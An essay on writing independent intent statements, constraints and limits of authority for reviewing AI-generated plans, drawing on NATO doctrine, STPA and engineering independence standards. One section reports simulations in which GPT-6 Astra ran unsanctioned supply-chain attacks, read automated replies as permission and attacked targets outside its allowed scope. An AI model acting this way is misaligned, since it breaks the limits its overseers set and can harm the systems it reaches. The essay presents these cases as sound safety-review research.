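NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) accepts an assumption as valid only if it is logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. It also forbids planners to assume away a critical problem, such as by assuming that an adversary lacks some capability or that their own forces will succeed. Planners must list each assumption as a risk and, if one proves false, plan an alternative branch of the operation. "The database will be quiet overnight" would fail this rule because preventing the loss of new data is the weekend's critical problem.

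### Finding the right level by asking why and how

An intent statement can easily be too specific or too general. "Close the ward application at 22:00" copies the plan's method, while "keep patients safe" excludes almost nothing.

KAOS, a method for working out software requirements that Axel van Lamsweerde and colleagues developed from the early 1990s, arranges goals in a tree. An analyst moves up the tree to a goal's purpose by asking why someone wants it, and down to more specific goals by asking how they could achieve it. The specific goals are a complete refinement of the one above if, together with known facts about the domain, they are enough to guarantee it. This is the same relation as in the Zave–Jackson formula, repeated at every level. The analyst stops when they can assign responsibility for each goal at the bottom to a single person, device or program.

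The questions produce a ladder like this one for the hospital, from purpose to method:

| Statement | Plans that it excludes |
|---|---|
| Patients stay safe | Almost none, since anyone can claim that their plan keeps patients safe |
| Clinicians can treat every patient from a complete and current record | Plans that lose, corrupt or delay records |
| Every record entered up to 06:00 can be opened in the new system at that time | Plans that leave out results arriving overnight |
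| Nobody enters data while the copying runs | Some bad plans, but also any good plan that keeps both systems in step while people work |
| The ward application closes at 22:00 | Every plan that doesn't use this step |

The second and third statements belong in the intent statement, and the last two don't. The dividing line is the point where a goal can be met in more than one way. For example, a hospital can transfer every record by stopping all data entry during the copying, or by letting people carry on and sending each new entry to both systems. KAOS records such choices as alternative branches of the tree. The planner chooses the branch, so the intent statement should stop at the goal directly above the alternatives.

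A writer can test any sentence in the statement by trying to think of a bad plan that it rules out and a good plan that it allows despite an unusual method. If no such bad plan comes to mind, the sentence is too general, and the writer should ask "how?". If no such good plan comes to mind, it is too specific, and the writer should ask "why?". For example, "nobody enters data while the copying runs" is too specific. Asking "why?" leads to the requirement that the statement should contain, which is that no entry gets lost.

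Sometimes people do care about the method itself. The hospital may have promised its staff that nobody will work a double shift, or a law may require it to keep the old database for some years. The statement can include these requirements as constraints, each with its reason, so that a reviewer can tell a deliberate restriction from one included out of habit.

Asking why a goal matters can go on indefinitely, and after four or five rounds the answer for most projects is human welfare. A sensible place to stop is the goal that the people who commissioned the plan are responsible for, with one line on how it serves the goal above it. The hospital's managers, for example, can decide what counts as a complete record, but they aren't responsible for deciding what the health service is for.

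In *Intent specifications* (2000), Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, organizes a document around the same questions. The levels of an intent specification run from the system's purpose at the top, through its design principles and visible behaviour, to the code. Readers can look one level up to learn why a part of the design exists and one level down to learn how it works. Leveson puts constraints and assumptions at the top level with the goals, so readers don't have to infer them from the design. She based this structure partly on cognitive psychology research into how people solve problems.

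The links between levels also help when requirements change. Navarro, Leveson and Lundqvist, in *Semantic Decoupling*, use features of intent specifications to reduce the effect of such changes on a design, tracing which parts depend on which. In the hospital's case, each step of the plan could link to the entry it serves, so the reviewers would know which steps to recheck if the deadline moved. The links could also help reviewers find missing steps, which guide words cannot do, because a requirement that no step serves is a sign that a step is missing.

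Intent specifications were meant for software, where the same project usually writes every level. For an AI system's plan, only the top level has to be independent of the planner. If the planner also writes the upper levels, the document's answer to every "why" will agree with the plan, even if the plan is wrong.

### Military planning as a working precedent

Armed forces have long separated the purpose of an operation from the plan for it. Under NATO's doctrine, whose current edition dates from June 2026, a commander and a planning staff first analyse the mission they have received from above. The commander then issues an initial intent and planning guidance before the staff develops courses of action, which are the candidate plans the commander will choose from.

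NATO describes the initial intent as "a succinct, written description of how the commander visualises the operation". It has no fixed format, but at a minimum the commander must:

- establish the purpose of the main activities, in terms of the conditions and objectives to achieve;
- indicate whether those activities will run at the same time or one after another;
- identify which risks are acceptable and which are not;
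- relate the intent to the objectives of the level above.

Most of this matches the parts of an intent statement. Purpose corresponds to the goal, and acceptable risks correspond to constraints and priorities. The link to higher objectives is an answer to "why?" one level up. The end state also comes from a higher level, since NATO's political authorities set it and the commander's objectives have to lead to it. But the item about running activities together or in sequence concerns method, so even an organisation that has practised this for generations doesn't completely separate intent from method.

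The staff also write criteria for success that describe the desired situation in measurable terms. They use measures of performance to track whether the force carried out its tasks, and measures of effectiveness to track whether the situation changed as intended. If the plan is faulty, the force can meet every measure of performance while the measures of effectiveness show no progress.

NATO sets five tests for a tentative course of action:

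| Test | Question | What the staff need in order to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Is it possible with the time, space and resources likely to be available? | True assumptions |
| Acceptability | Are the likely achievements worth the expected costs, including casualties and collateral effects? | Soft constraints and priorities |
| Completeness and compliance | Does it cover who, what, when, where, why and to some extent how, and does it follow doctrine? | The plan itself and the doctrine |
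| Exclusivity | Is it different enough from the other courses of action? | At least one other plan |
| Suitability | Does it accomplish the mission and comply with the planning guidance? | The goal, requirements and constraints |

The staff must adjust or reject a course of action that fails any of the five tests, and should not show it to the commander. The hospital's plan would do well on completeness because it gives a time and an action for everything. It would also look feasible to anyone who believed its W. But it fails on suitability, the test that most needs a statement from outside the plan.

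An ordinary HAZOP has no counterpart to exclusivity, since it dropped the old method-study requirement to compare the chosen way with alternatives. That comparison would be easy to bring back for AI systems, because asking for a second plan that uses a different method takes minutes. If reviewers had two hospital plans, one that stops data entry and one that doesn't, they would ask what the difference depends on, and that might well lead them to the laboratory. In an emergency, however, NATO lets a commander direct the staff to work on a single course of action.

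The five tests are in the doctrine before any operation begins. The commander adds selection criteria for the particular operation in the planning guidance, before the staff develop courses of action. The commander may modify these criteria after a first look at the tentative courses of action, and finalizes the intent only after deciding on one. So the precedent supports writing the standard first and leaves room to correct it later. But someone who has taken a liking to a plan can also adjust the criteria to suit it. A review of an AI system's plan would need at least to keep the original wording, so that people can see what changed after the plan arrived.

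Practice can fall short of doctrine. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* says that the intent is often not the commander's own expression of purpose. It allows the staff to recommend a text but says the final version should reflect the commander's own vision, and it quotes Field Marshal Slim, who commanded British forces in Burma in the Second World War, as saying that the intent should be "worded by the commander himself". If human staffs already end up writing the standard for their own plans, people working with an AI system that offers to draft everything will be at least as tempted to let it do the same.

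The precedent also looks better than it is, because a staff officer shares years of training with the commander and will usually know without being told that a plan to cross a bridge doesn't include permission to requisition the village next to it. Even so, NATO requires the staff to identify limitations on the commander's freedom of action, which can come from international law, the mandate or the conditions that member countries attach to their troops. A planner without that shared background needs these limitations in writing even more.

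### Why limits of authority need their own entry

Limits of authority are needed in addition to constraints because they restrict what the plan may act on, even when the outcome is good. Suppose one step reformats the pharmacy's data so that the new records system can read them more easily. No patient is harmed, every requirement is met, and the pharmacy may even be pleased. The records managers still have no right to approve that step, because the data aren't theirs and they don't know what else depends on them. If the statement contained only goals, requirements and constraints on outcomes, a reviewer would have no grounds for objecting.

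The behavior of AI systems is a practical reason to spell this out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that the OpenAI model took unsanctioned actions in simulated security tests more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The model's usual safeguards were off, and it may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The tests also examined what a model did while working, whereas a reviewer sees a proposal before anyone acts on it. They are still good evidence that a capable model won't reliably infer the limits of its task.

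Unclear instructions may be part of the cause. In an earlier test by AISI, agents running on an OpenAI model had live internet access to download tools. The instructions identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, but according to OpenAI, nobody explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. The model then took two unsanctioned actions, and AISI names the omission as a potential contributing cause. Lists of forbidden systems tend to leave gaps like this because nobody can name everything that a plan should leave alone. It is safer to list what the plan may affect and put everything else out of bounds. The entry should also distinguish reading from changing, as the hospital's does for the pharmacy.

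The hospital's statement should include a separate line on permission that names the person who can extend a limit and makes clear that neither silence nor an automatic reply counts as consent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in AISI's simulations the model often requested permission before acting and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

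A model may ignore a clear limit. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked simulated targets on the internet even when AISI's instructions confined the test to a list of local systems. The written entry lets a reviewer reject a step that reaches into the pharmacy's data, but the hospital has to withhold the password to stop an agent that takes such a step anyway.

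## Can a list of unacceptable outcomes replace a statement of purpose?

The hospital's managers needed a ward manager, a pharmacist and the head of the laboratory to help them describe a successful move. They could probably have described a disaster on their own, such as a nurse giving penicillin to a patient whose allergy record had vanished. Some safety engineers start by listing the outcomes that nobody will accept, then look for every way a plan could lead to one. Taken to its limit, this approach means that reviewers need no design intent. It suits plans from AI systems because people who couldn't have planned a job themselves often know which outcomes they would not accept.

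The best-known method of this kind is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its main guide, Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), treats safety as keeping a system within limits, whether or not any part has broken. The handbook tells analysts trained in older methods not to write hazards as deviations from specified functions, since "we cannot assume that the defined and specified functions are safe and correct". HAZOP makes roughly that assumption. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) set HAZOP aside for its study of an AI company partly because HAZOP presupposes a clear design intent.

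### From losses to constraints

In the first of STPA's four steps, stakeholders list their *losses*, meaning damage to anything they value that they would find unacceptable. Loss of life is usually the first entry, but Leveson and Thomas also allow pollution, leaked information and lost reputation.

The analysts then identify the *hazards*, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. The designers or operators must be able to control a hazard. A nuclear plant's operators can't control the wind that carries radioactive material towards a city, so the hazard is the release of the material. "Brake failure" doesn't qualify because it is only one cause of a hazard, and "unsafe flight" doesn't because it leaves open what unsafe means. Leveson and Thomas suggest no more than about seven to ten hazards.

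Stating the opposite of a hazard gives a *system-level constraint*. If the hazard is that aircraft come closer together than the minimum separation, the constraint is that they must keep at least that separation. A second constraint is that if they don't, someone or something must detect the violation and prevent a collision. Neither constraint specifies a warning device, because choosing one this early could rule out a better solution.

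The second step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. A controller may be a person, a program or an organisation. Each has a *process model*, its belief about the state of whatever it controls, and that belief can be wrong.

The third step takes each command, or control action, and asks how it could lead to a hazard. There are four kinds of *unsafe control action*, which Leveson and Thomas illustrate with an aircraft's automatic brakes:

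- The controller doesn't give the command when it is needed. The brakes stay off after landing.
- The controller gives the command when it is harmful. The brakes come on during a normal take-off.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The brakes come on too long after touchdown.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long. The brakes release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

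Each entry has to include the circumstances, since braking is dangerous only at certain moments. Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe command provably complete, meaning that every unsafe command fits one of them, but a team may still not think of every circumstance. Each entry can be rewritten as a constraint on the controller, such as "the automatic brakes must not come on during a normal take-off".

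In the last step, analysts look for *loss scenarios*, the reasons a controller might act unsafely or a safe command might not take effect. For example, the wheel-speed signal may briefly read zero while the anti-skid system is active. The brake controller then treats the aircraft as stopped and doesn't brake. This can happen even when the sensor and the software are both working as designed.

This takes a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios.

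### Opening a pump for maintenance

In a constructed example, a pump moves a hot, corrosive liquid and needs a new seal. An AI system proposes this sequence:

1. Stop the pump and lock its motor off.
2. Close the suction valve, where liquid enters.
3. Open the drain valve for five minutes, then close it.
4. Let the pump cool for an hour.
5. Close the discharge valve, where liquid leaves.
6. Unbolt the pump's cover.

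The pipe beyond the discharge valve stays under pressure because a second pump also feeds it. A non-return valve is meant to stop liquid from flowing back out of that pipe, but it lets a little through, which does no harm in normal running.

The reviewers list one loss, injury to a worker. The hazard is that someone opens a line, including the pump, while it is under pressure. The constraint is that nobody opens a line unless it is isolated and vented. The operator is the controller, and the reviewers use a drawing of the pipework to identify the possible control actions, including any that the plan omits.

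| Kind of unsafe control action | Example | Does the plan include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The operator never drains the pump before unbolting the cover | No |
| Given when harmful | The operator unbolts the cover while the pump is under pressure | Yes, at step 6 |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator drains the pump before closing the discharge valve | Yes, at step 3 |
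| Stopped too soon or lasting too long | The operator closes the drain valve before the cover is off | Yes, at step 3 |

During the hour of cooling, liquid seeps back through the non-return valve until the pump is full and under pressure again. Closing the discharge valve then traps the liquid inside. An operator who follows every step will be sprayed with hot liquid when they unbolt the cover.

A hurried reviewer could still approve this plan. It closes both valves and drains the pump, so the reviewer may tick both "isolated" and "vented". The constraint reveals the fault only if the reviewer checks whether the pump is both isolated and vented when the cover comes off.

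STPA is a worst-case method, so Leveson and Thomas keep an unsafe action on the list even when a safeguard exists. The planner therefore can't dismiss the action by saying that the non-return valve should have held, and the reviewers don't have to know that this particular valve leaks. The search for loss scenarios also shows that the operator wouldn't notice the problem, because they watched the pump drain an hour earlier and it has no pressure gauge to show otherwise. A better plan would close the discharge valve before draining, leave the drain open until the cover is off and fit a gauge.

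The reviewers needed only the constraint, the drawing and the steps. They did not have to know why the pump was being opened, so the finding would have been the same if the planner had explained its purpose wrongly or not at all. The rule that material A must exceed material B in BSI's reactor also came from a hazard, but the team read that rule as part of the design intent, whereas in this review the constraint is separate from the plan. Because the control actions come from the drawing, reviewers could also use the first row to catch a plan that omitted draining the pump, which they would probably miss with guide words.

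### Hazards in a system that works as designed

Carmakers have separate standards for harm caused by faults and harm caused by a design that works as intended. ISO 26262, the main standard on electrical and electronic faults in road vehicles, covers situations in which an item's "malfunctioning behaviour will result in a hazardous event" (quoted by Raeisdanaei and colleagues). ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise without a malfunction, including those from foreseeable misuse.

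The standard traces such hazards to two kinds of insufficiency. Suppose a car has a system that keeps it in its lane. If low sun blinds the camera, the system's performance is insufficient. If the specification requires the system to follow painted lines but doesn't cover roadworks, where old and new lines cross, the specification is insufficient. The car can then steer into a barrier while doing exactly what its designers specified. Low sun and crossed lines are *triggering conditions*, circumstances that turn an insufficiency into a hazard.

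Under ISO 21448, developers first describe what a driving function is for and how it should behave, instead of simply starting with a list of accidents. They then treat that description as a possible source of danger rather than assuming it is right. They sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. For the known hazardous scenarios, they change the function or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. They also test widely to find hazardous scenarios that nobody had thought of.

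The pump plan has the same kind of fault as the lane-keeping specification. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft whose computer disabled the thrusters in the air because it had wrongly registered a landing. The software "worked as designed", and no component had failed in any way the engineers had defined.

### What STPA has found in AI systems

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They defined six losses and eight hazards, one of which was that safeguards don't match what the deployed model can do. In one unsafe control action, the oversight team stops an agent only after it has produced harmful output. That could happen because the company's decision procedure is slow or a warning sits in a queue. An evaluation of the model alone would miss both causes. But Carlucci and colleagues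 had no operating data and didn't confirm that any of the hazards occur in practice. They also expect other analysts working from the same documents to draw a different control structure and find different hazards.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that an AI system may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to a hazard. They wrote prompts for finding causes of hazards in each part of a control loop and demonstrated them on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The framework covers a simple loop without groups of agents, and it doesn't address whether the AI's goals match those of its users. The single demonstration shows how to use the prompts but not how many causes they miss.

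The most direct measurement comes from Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026). In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, they applied STPA to a tool that uses language models to write STPA analyses. The hazards included an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed while errors were unresolved. From such hazards they derived 29 rules, 21 for the analysis that the tool writes and eight for the machinery around it. They tested the 21 analysis rules on 20 adversarial cases that they hadn't used to write the rules. The mean safety score rose from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no such difference.

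The test covers only twenty cases, and it measures whether the rules improve the tool's output, not whether the analysis found all the hazards. Tetteh and colleagues also report that their measure of coverage jumped to its maximum in an earlier trial, but not when they repeated the trial under fixed settings.

*RL-STPA* (2026), a method for agents that learn by trial and error, keeps STPA's first step of identifying losses, hazards and constraints. But analysts look for loss scenarios by experimenting on the trained agent instead of studying the control structure. This may suit a learned system whose reasoning nobody can read.

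These applications are evidence that analysts can use STPA to find plausible hazards in AI systems. It is less clear how much they support using it on a plan awaiting approval. They cover systems that run for months, and someone with an afternoon to review one plan probably can't work through hundreds of loss scenarios.

### Plans that break no rule and achieve nothing

A plan can avoid every outcome on a list of prohibitions and still fail to achieve its purpose. A plan to leave the pump alone never opens a line under pressure, but the seal goes on leaking. A plan to keep the hospital's old records system lets every ward read its patients' allergies all weekend, but the hospital loses support for that system at the end of the month. The failure is harder to spot when the plan involves a lot of careful work, such as applying the corrected pump sequence to the wrong pump, which injures nobody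 but leaves the leak unrepaired.

STPA partly addresses this, because failing to act is one of its four kinds of unsafe control action. Its constraints therefore include duties as well as prohibitions. For example, an aircraft's automatic brakes *must* come on after landing. If the leaking seal could burn someone, leaving it alone would also be unsafe. But the duty exists only where inaction leads to a listed loss. If the leak only wastes liquid and the list contains only injuries, the list provides no reason to object to leaving the seal alone.

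A small AI agent shows how easily duties can be empty. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) considers a calendar agent that resolves clashes between appointments. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent moves a work meeting to make room and tells a colleague why. The paper starts from what each stakeholder values. A leak counts as a loss because the user values privacy, and so does a delay in telling the other people at the meeting, because they value timely news.

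They turn these losses into two rules. No email may contain information that must be kept private from its recipient, and every change to an event must be followed directly by an email to each attendee. Although the second rule imposes a duty, an agent that never changes an event satisfies both. Such an agent fails at its only purpose, because it leaves every clash unresolved.

Doshi and colleagues checked their two rules in a formal model of limited size. Some sequences of actions in the model leaked private data without the rules, but none did with them. They also confirmed that the rules still allowed useful sequences, such as moving an event and telling the participants without a leak. Choosing that second check required knowing what the agent is for. The check shows only that the agent could do its job under the rules, since neither rule requires it to.

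### Counting a failed mission as a loss

STPA's fuller answer is to include failure to achieve the system's purpose in the list of unacceptable outcomes. Leveson and Thomas include "loss of mission" among their example losses, and an unmanned aircraft not completing its surveillance mission among their hazards. In *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial*, Thomas lists two hazards for a chemical reactor, the release of a toxic chemical and being "unable to produce chemical X".

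*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) goes further by listing a lack of personalization as a loss for an app that recommends walking trails, even though this is not an accident. A plan that does nothing fails on any of these lists.

This reintroduces a statement of purpose. Nobody can write "unable to produce chemical X" without knowing that the plant exists to make X, and the opposite of that hazard, "the plant must be able to produce chemical X", is a goal. For the hospital, the loss would be that clinicians can't treat patients from complete and current records, and the opposite of that loss is the goal the managers had already written. In Leveson and Thomas's procedure, stakeholders first say what they value and what their goals are, then translate each value or goal into a loss.

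Analysts also need to know a system's purpose to define its hazards, even when the only loss is death. An aircraft in flight could lead to deaths in a worst-case environment, but Leveson and Thomas don't count being in flight as a hazard because otherwise nobody would build aircraft. A hazard has to be a state the system can avoid while still accomplishing its goals, so analysts who don't know the goals can't tell which dangerous states to forbid.

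The claim that reviewers need no design intent is therefore right in one sense. STPA can find a planning fault without accepting the designer's view of how each element should behave. It still needs to know what the people who commissioned the work want to achieve. (The guidance on STPA from Eclipse, an open-source software organisation, defines the purpose of an analysis by its losses and hazards, but that is the purpose of the analysis and not of the system.)

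Writing a goal as a loss may still be useful because it makes people ask how the goal could fail, but it doesn't supply the numbers. Several of Leveson and Thomas's braking constraints have "TBD" (to be determined) in place of the number of seconds, which someone has to work out from the length of the runway and the speed of the aircraft. The hospital would have the same difficulty with "staff can't enter data for too long", which doesn't specify whether four hours is acceptable. Hazards also aren't the only thing to check. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), on validating AI agents, keeps STPA as the source of hazards and requirements but adds questions such as whether the evidence is still up to date and who is accountable.

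A list of prohibitions can be enough when the reviewers' only job is to stop dangerous work. For example, a safety office that issues permits for opening pumps may not need to know whether a new seal is good value, if someone else has checked that the permit is for the leaking pump.

### Missing losses and disputed ones

Suppose the reviewers correct the pump sequence, and the hot liquid now drains away from the workers and into a river. If injury is the only listed loss, the analysis contains no hazard or constraint involving the river. STPA links each finding to a loss, which makes the findings easy to justify but excludes pollution if no listed loss covers it. A statement of goals can omit the river just as easily. A limit of authority that listed only the pump and its pipework would protect the river even if nobody had thought of it.

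Analysts can make such gaps less likely by looking beyond the people who use a system. For the trail app, Hong and colleagues listed 20 kinds of stakeholder, including local businesses and the organisations that manage trails. With help from a language model, they then identified 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and merged the hazards into 50. One hazard was that the app might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas. They say they wouldn't have anticipated hazards like this without the systematic search. The app was an illustration, so the count doesn't show how many of the 50 hazards matter or how many are still missing.

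STPA also lets a team correct its list of hazards during the analysis. If a control action looks dangerous but leads to no listed hazard, Leveson and Thomas advise the team to consider adding one. A reviewer who felt uneasy about the river could therefore reopen the list, but would have to raise the concern without any prompting from it. Leveson and Thomas also ask analysts to document any losses they exclude on purpose, so that a later reader doesn't mistake the exclusion for an oversight.

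People may disagree about whether something is a loss. According to Barrett and colleagues, most writers treat losing control over an AI system as a hazard, a state that may lead to harm, but some count it as a harm in itself. A reviewer who counts it as a loss would reject a plan that briefly gives up control, while one who sees it only as a hazard might accept the plan once the team has blocked every route to injury or damage.

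Choosing whose losses to count matters even more. Carlucci and colleagues define losses from the AI developer's point of view, and treat loss of life and other harms to the public as losses for society, a stakeholder outside the system they analyse. They say they do this to keep the analysis manageable, and they note where the developer's level and society's connect. A city council reviewing the same company would presumably put the public's losses first.

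Leveson and Thomas would list any loss that any stakeholder finds unacceptable, and let the stakeholders rank the losses. That works when one plan can satisfy everybody, as with the calendar agent, where an email that gives the new time but not the reason serves both the user and the colleagues. It works less well for a pump repair if the maintenance team wants both pumps off and the production manager counts every hour without output as a loss. An agreed ranking would settle the matter, but the two would probably rank the losses differently. Doshi and colleagues include a step in which "we evaluate which losses are important enough to address", but a real organisation would first have to agree on who makes that decision.

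## Who should write the statement, and can another AI system do it?

The people accountable for the outcome should write the statement, because it is up to them which losses count. A writer other than the planner can still repeat the planner's mistakes. Suppose the hospital's managers hire a consultant to write the intent statement for the move, and he starts by reading the planner's proposal. He may well copy its mistaken claim that "nothing enters the database after 22:00" into his list of facts, and the reviewers will then check the plan against the same mistake.

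A statement can be independent of the plan in its author, its information and its timing. Independence of *author* means that someone other than the planner writes it. Independence of *information* means that the writer hasn't used the plan or anything derived from it, such as the planner's summary. Independence of *timing* means that the writer finishes before the plan exists. A statement can have any of these without the others, as some constructed cases from the hospital show:

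| How the statement came about | Author | Information | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consultant reads the plan and then writes the statement | Yes | No | No |
| The planner lists the requirements before it starts planning | No | Yes | Yes |
| The plan arrives on Thursday, and a ward manager who hasn't seen it writes the statement on Friday | Yes | Yes | No |
| The managers and heads of department write the statement before they ask for a plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |

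Timing matters mostly because it is easy to prove. A file saved on Wednesday can't contain anything from a plan that arrived on Thursday, whereas the ward manager can only give her word that nobody mentioned the 22:00 closure to her over lunch. (NATO's commanders likewise set their selection criteria before the staff develop courses of action.)

### What engineers mean by an independent reviewer

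Engineering standards give more guidance on the author than on information or timing. The engineers' association IEEE (2005) defines three kinds of independence in the 2004 edition of IEEE 1012, its standard for verifying and validating software. IEEE (2025) has since published a new edition, so the details below may have changed.

*Technical* independence means that the reviewers did not help develop the software. They should form their own understanding of the problem and of how the system solves it, and use their own tools or test any they share with the developers. *Managerial* independence means that a separate organisation is responsible for the review. It chooses what to examine, how and when, and can report its findings without the developers' approval. *Financial* independence means that the developers don't control the review's budget, so they can't cut the review short by diverting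 its funds.

IEEE grades five common arrangements by how much of each they achieve:

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | Separate staff who report to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
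| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably people who didn't do the work | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, who mainly check that colleagues follow procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Regulations and standards generally require the classical form where an error could kill people. An advantage of the internal form is that the reviewers know the system, but IEEE warns that they may overlook an error because they share the assumptions that hid it from the developers. If the hospital asked a second session of the planner's own model to write the statement, the arrangement would be internal at best. The second session has no stake in the first one's plan, but it has the same training and probably many of the same assumptions.

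A HAZOP leader is only partly independent. BSI wants the leader to be at a distance from the design team, which provides some technical independence, but the project manager appoints the leader and supplies the resources, so the leader has little managerial or financial independence. BSI partly makes up for this by saying that people from both the contractor and the client should take part if a contractor designed the system. In a review of an AI system's plan, whoever runs the planner is in the contractor's position and can explain the plan when the review begins, but only the client's side should write the statement.

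For the hospital, managerial independence depends on who can change the statement after the plan has failed a check. If the project team can delete a constraint to meet its deadline, it hardly matters who wrote the constraint. Financial independence may depend on who pays for the pharmacist's afternoon of work. If the money comes out of the project's budget, the team can easily save money by leaving the pharmacist out.

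The evidence that outside reviewers find more problems is mostly testimony. NASA's software handbook reports that problems on the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station were found well into operations, even though the agency's best engineers had worked on both. It credits new perspectives and tools with finding further problems. That is plausible, but the handbook is arguing for NASA's own independent reviewers.

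### Separate evaluators still need criteria

Some proposals for advanced AI build this kind of separation into the system. Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple have each proposed an *open agency*, in which some AI systems generate plans and others evaluate them, so that no system approves its own work. This removes an obvious conflict of interest, but the evaluator still needs criteria, and the separation would achieve very little if those came from the plan. In Dalrymple's version, people's preferences are worked out before the planning starts.

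A planning framework for language models shows how easily criteria and plan can mix. Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, gave different parts of the work to separate calls to a language model. The framework works roughly like this:

1. A constraint agent reads the task description and lists hard constraints, unless the user has supplied some. A second agent lists softer guidelines.
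2. A third agent drafts a general plan.
3. All three agents then read the task, the lists and the draft, and revise their own parts. They repeat this until the lists stop changing or they reach a set limit.
4. Other modules adapt the plan to the particular case, usually in two to four different ways. An evaluator scores each version from 0 to 100, partly on how well it meets the constraints, and the highest score wins.

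The first list of constraints doesn't depend on any plan. But from the second round on, the constraint agent can see the draft, so the constraints it adds may come from the plan they will later be used to judge. If the hospital's draft closed the ward application at 22:00, the agent might add "no data may arrive after 22:00", and the plan would then meet a constraint that was copied from it. Srivastava and colleagues call their evaluator unbiased, and it does score each version separately, but it uses these constraints to do so.

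The hospital could easily fix this for a review by saving the list before the first draft exists and marking everything added later as written after the plan. Reviewers could still use the additions, but they would know to check them against another source.

GRASP shows that listing constraints and guidelines helps a model to plan. On a test of scheduling meetings, OpenAI's GPT-4o found the right time in 75.4% of cases with the full framework and in 58.5% without the constraints and guidelines. The researchers removed the two together, so the constraints' own contribution is unknown. The test also measured whether the final answer was right, not whether the list of constraints was complete. A scheduling problem gives the model everyone's calendar, whereas nobody had told the hospital's planner about the laboratory's machines. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the framework brought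 no significant gain, and Srivastava and colleagues accept that it can't make up for a model's lack of knowledge about a field.

### AI systems can suggest hazards that people left out

*Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) reports an early experiment with the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. The researchers described three versions of a water heater and asked 78 STPA questions about them, such as whether switching the heater on too early could make the water dangerously hot. They then marked every word of the answers as useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

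Of the 78 answers, 64% contained something useful and 59% contained something incorrect. As the heater became more complicated, the share of incorrect words rose from 11% to 36%. Current models are far more capable, so these figures are a poor guide to what a model would get wrong today.

Diemert and Weber had to tell ChatGPT that there were no dangerous events beyond those on their list, because in early trials it had described others, such as the water in the tank freezing. They treated this as a nuisance because they wanted answers about the listed events, but anyone listing constraints for an intent statement would want such suggestions. In the final description of the heater, the surroundings stayed above 0 °C, so the tank wouldn't freeze, but the suggestion would still give someone a reason to ask whether the boiler room stays that warm in January.

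Diemert and Weber also found that reading ChatGPT's reasons made them think harder and sometimes led them to insights that weren't in the answer. This is only their own impression, but Hong and colleagues reported something similar when a language model helped them list hazards for their trail app. A person can discard a wrong suggestion in a few seconds, but a missing constraint may go unnoticed until the plan does harm. So a model that is often wrong can still be worth asking if somebody who knows the work reads its answers.

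### How often do separate authors make the same mistakes?

A second AI system adds most if it notices what the first author missed. Suppose that two checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that both miss the same fault is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the misses are correlated, the chance is higher:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is the chance that each checker misses a fault, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both checkers always miss the same faults. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the chance that both miss a fault is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 faults, the first checker misses 100. An independent second checker would find 90 of those, but the correlated one finds only 45. The second checker is still worth having, but anyone who assumed independence would expect 10 faults to remain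 rather than 55.

The classic evidence on whether separate authors fail separately comes from programming. In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and letting the programs vote, a method known as N-version programming. The estimates of its reliability assumed that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption. (This is the same Nancy Leveson who later developed intent specifications.)

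Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and determined whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After a program passed a 200-case acceptance test, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

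Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the failures had been unrelated, at least two programs would have failed together on only about 127 cases.

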